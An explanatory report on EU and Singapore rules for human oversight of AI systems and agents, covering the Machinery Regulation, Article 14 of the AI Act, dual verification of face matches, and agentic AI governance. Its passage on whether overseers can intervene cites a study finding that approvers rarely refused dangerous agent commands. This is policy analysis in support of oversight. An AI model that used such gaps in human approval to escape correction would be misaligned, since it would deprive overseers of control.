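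The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a machine, manufacturers must assess its risks, reduce them through design and guards, and document the result. They can check most machines themselves, but an outside body must take part for a few categories. One such category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A camera system that keeps learning in the factory clearly belongs in this category, but it is less clear how the phrase applies to a model that learned everything before it was sold.

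The regulation also requires that machines whose control systems evolve in this way stay within their defined task and range of movement, and that people be able to correct them at any time. The limits on task and movement are set in advance, so they don't depend on anyone watching. Robot standards such as ISO 10218 give the practical detail.

This approach suits a robot arm better than a literal reading of Article 14. Nobody can usefully review a stop that has to happen in a tenth of a second, and a button that let a worker override it would make the arm more dangerous. So human oversight of the camera system has to mean that engineers test it, read its records and take the arm out of service if the system fails to detect people.

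The law may also encourage manufacturers to keep safety functions separate from learned models. Under the amended Act, AI used only for automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If a conventional scanner stops the arm whatever the learned model does, the manufacturer can argue more convincingly that a model failure would not endanger anyone. That argument wouldn't work for dangers the scanner can't detect, such as a robot pouring boiling water over someone's hand.

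### Can the overseer really intervene?

The main criticism of Article 14 is that it can put a person in charge who has no real chance of preventing harm. A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that the Act relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they often can't see how a model reached its result. Anthropic's August study of approval prompts supports the critics. A company could also blame an overseer who had no power to prevent the harm.

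Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires more than a human's presence. The provider must make effective oversight possible, and the overseer must be able to understand the system and stop it. On a natural reading, a supervisor who has 0.4 seconds to stop a robot arm does not satisfy the article, even if she is formally designated as the overseer. The article also treats oversight as a way to address risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy.

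This is a good answer to the claim that the law accepts token oversight, but it doesn't settle whether regulators could detect token oversight in practice. Article 14 doesn't say what share of errors an overseer should catch or how quickly she must be able to act, while the EU's trading rules require alerts within five seconds. Article 14 also requires only that people can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system, and someone who knows about automation bias can still give in to it.

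The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. A second person helps only if the checks are reasonably good to begin with. If each caught 13.6 per cent of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, and their misses were independent, together they would catch

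$$1 - 0.864^2 \approx 0.25$$

or about a quarter. Checking faces is a different task, so the real figure could be much higher.

Better records would help regulators. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission-hosted discussion site, describes a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation and asks whether the hospital could show six months later what the doctor had seen and which version of the model had made the recommendation. Such a record could show that an overseer never had the information she needed.

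Even a complete record wouldn't show how many errors a recruiter misses. An employer could measure that by adding 50 made-up applications with obviously wrong scores and counting how many the recruiters correct. If they corrected only seven, the employer would know that its oversight was failing. Article 14 doesn't require such a test, though the forthcoming technical standards could.

### Guidance on agents, and Singapore's approach

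The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which already includes the new dates, explains that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them. An agent is therefore high-risk only if its use or its role in a product makes it so. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that providers of agents also have duties under the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act, the revised Product Liability Directive and several other laws.

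Autonomy matters more in the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission says a model's level of autonomy and use of tools can decide whether officials designate it as posing "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and manage the model's risks, including those from its use in agents. Because these duties apply to the developer, an employer can't use them to determine which of an agent's actions need approval. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary and is seeking outside help to evaluate their safety.

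Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help end users act responsibly. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records a revision in May.

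The framework applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes that following it is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Singapore's framework was written for systems such as an assistant that e-mails clients by itself, but companies can choose not to follow it. In the EU, Article 14 does not apply to that assistant because writing to clients is not a listed use. Ranking job applicants is a listed use, and from December 2027 an EU employer that puts an untrained recruiter in charge of a new applicant-ranking system will be breaking the law.
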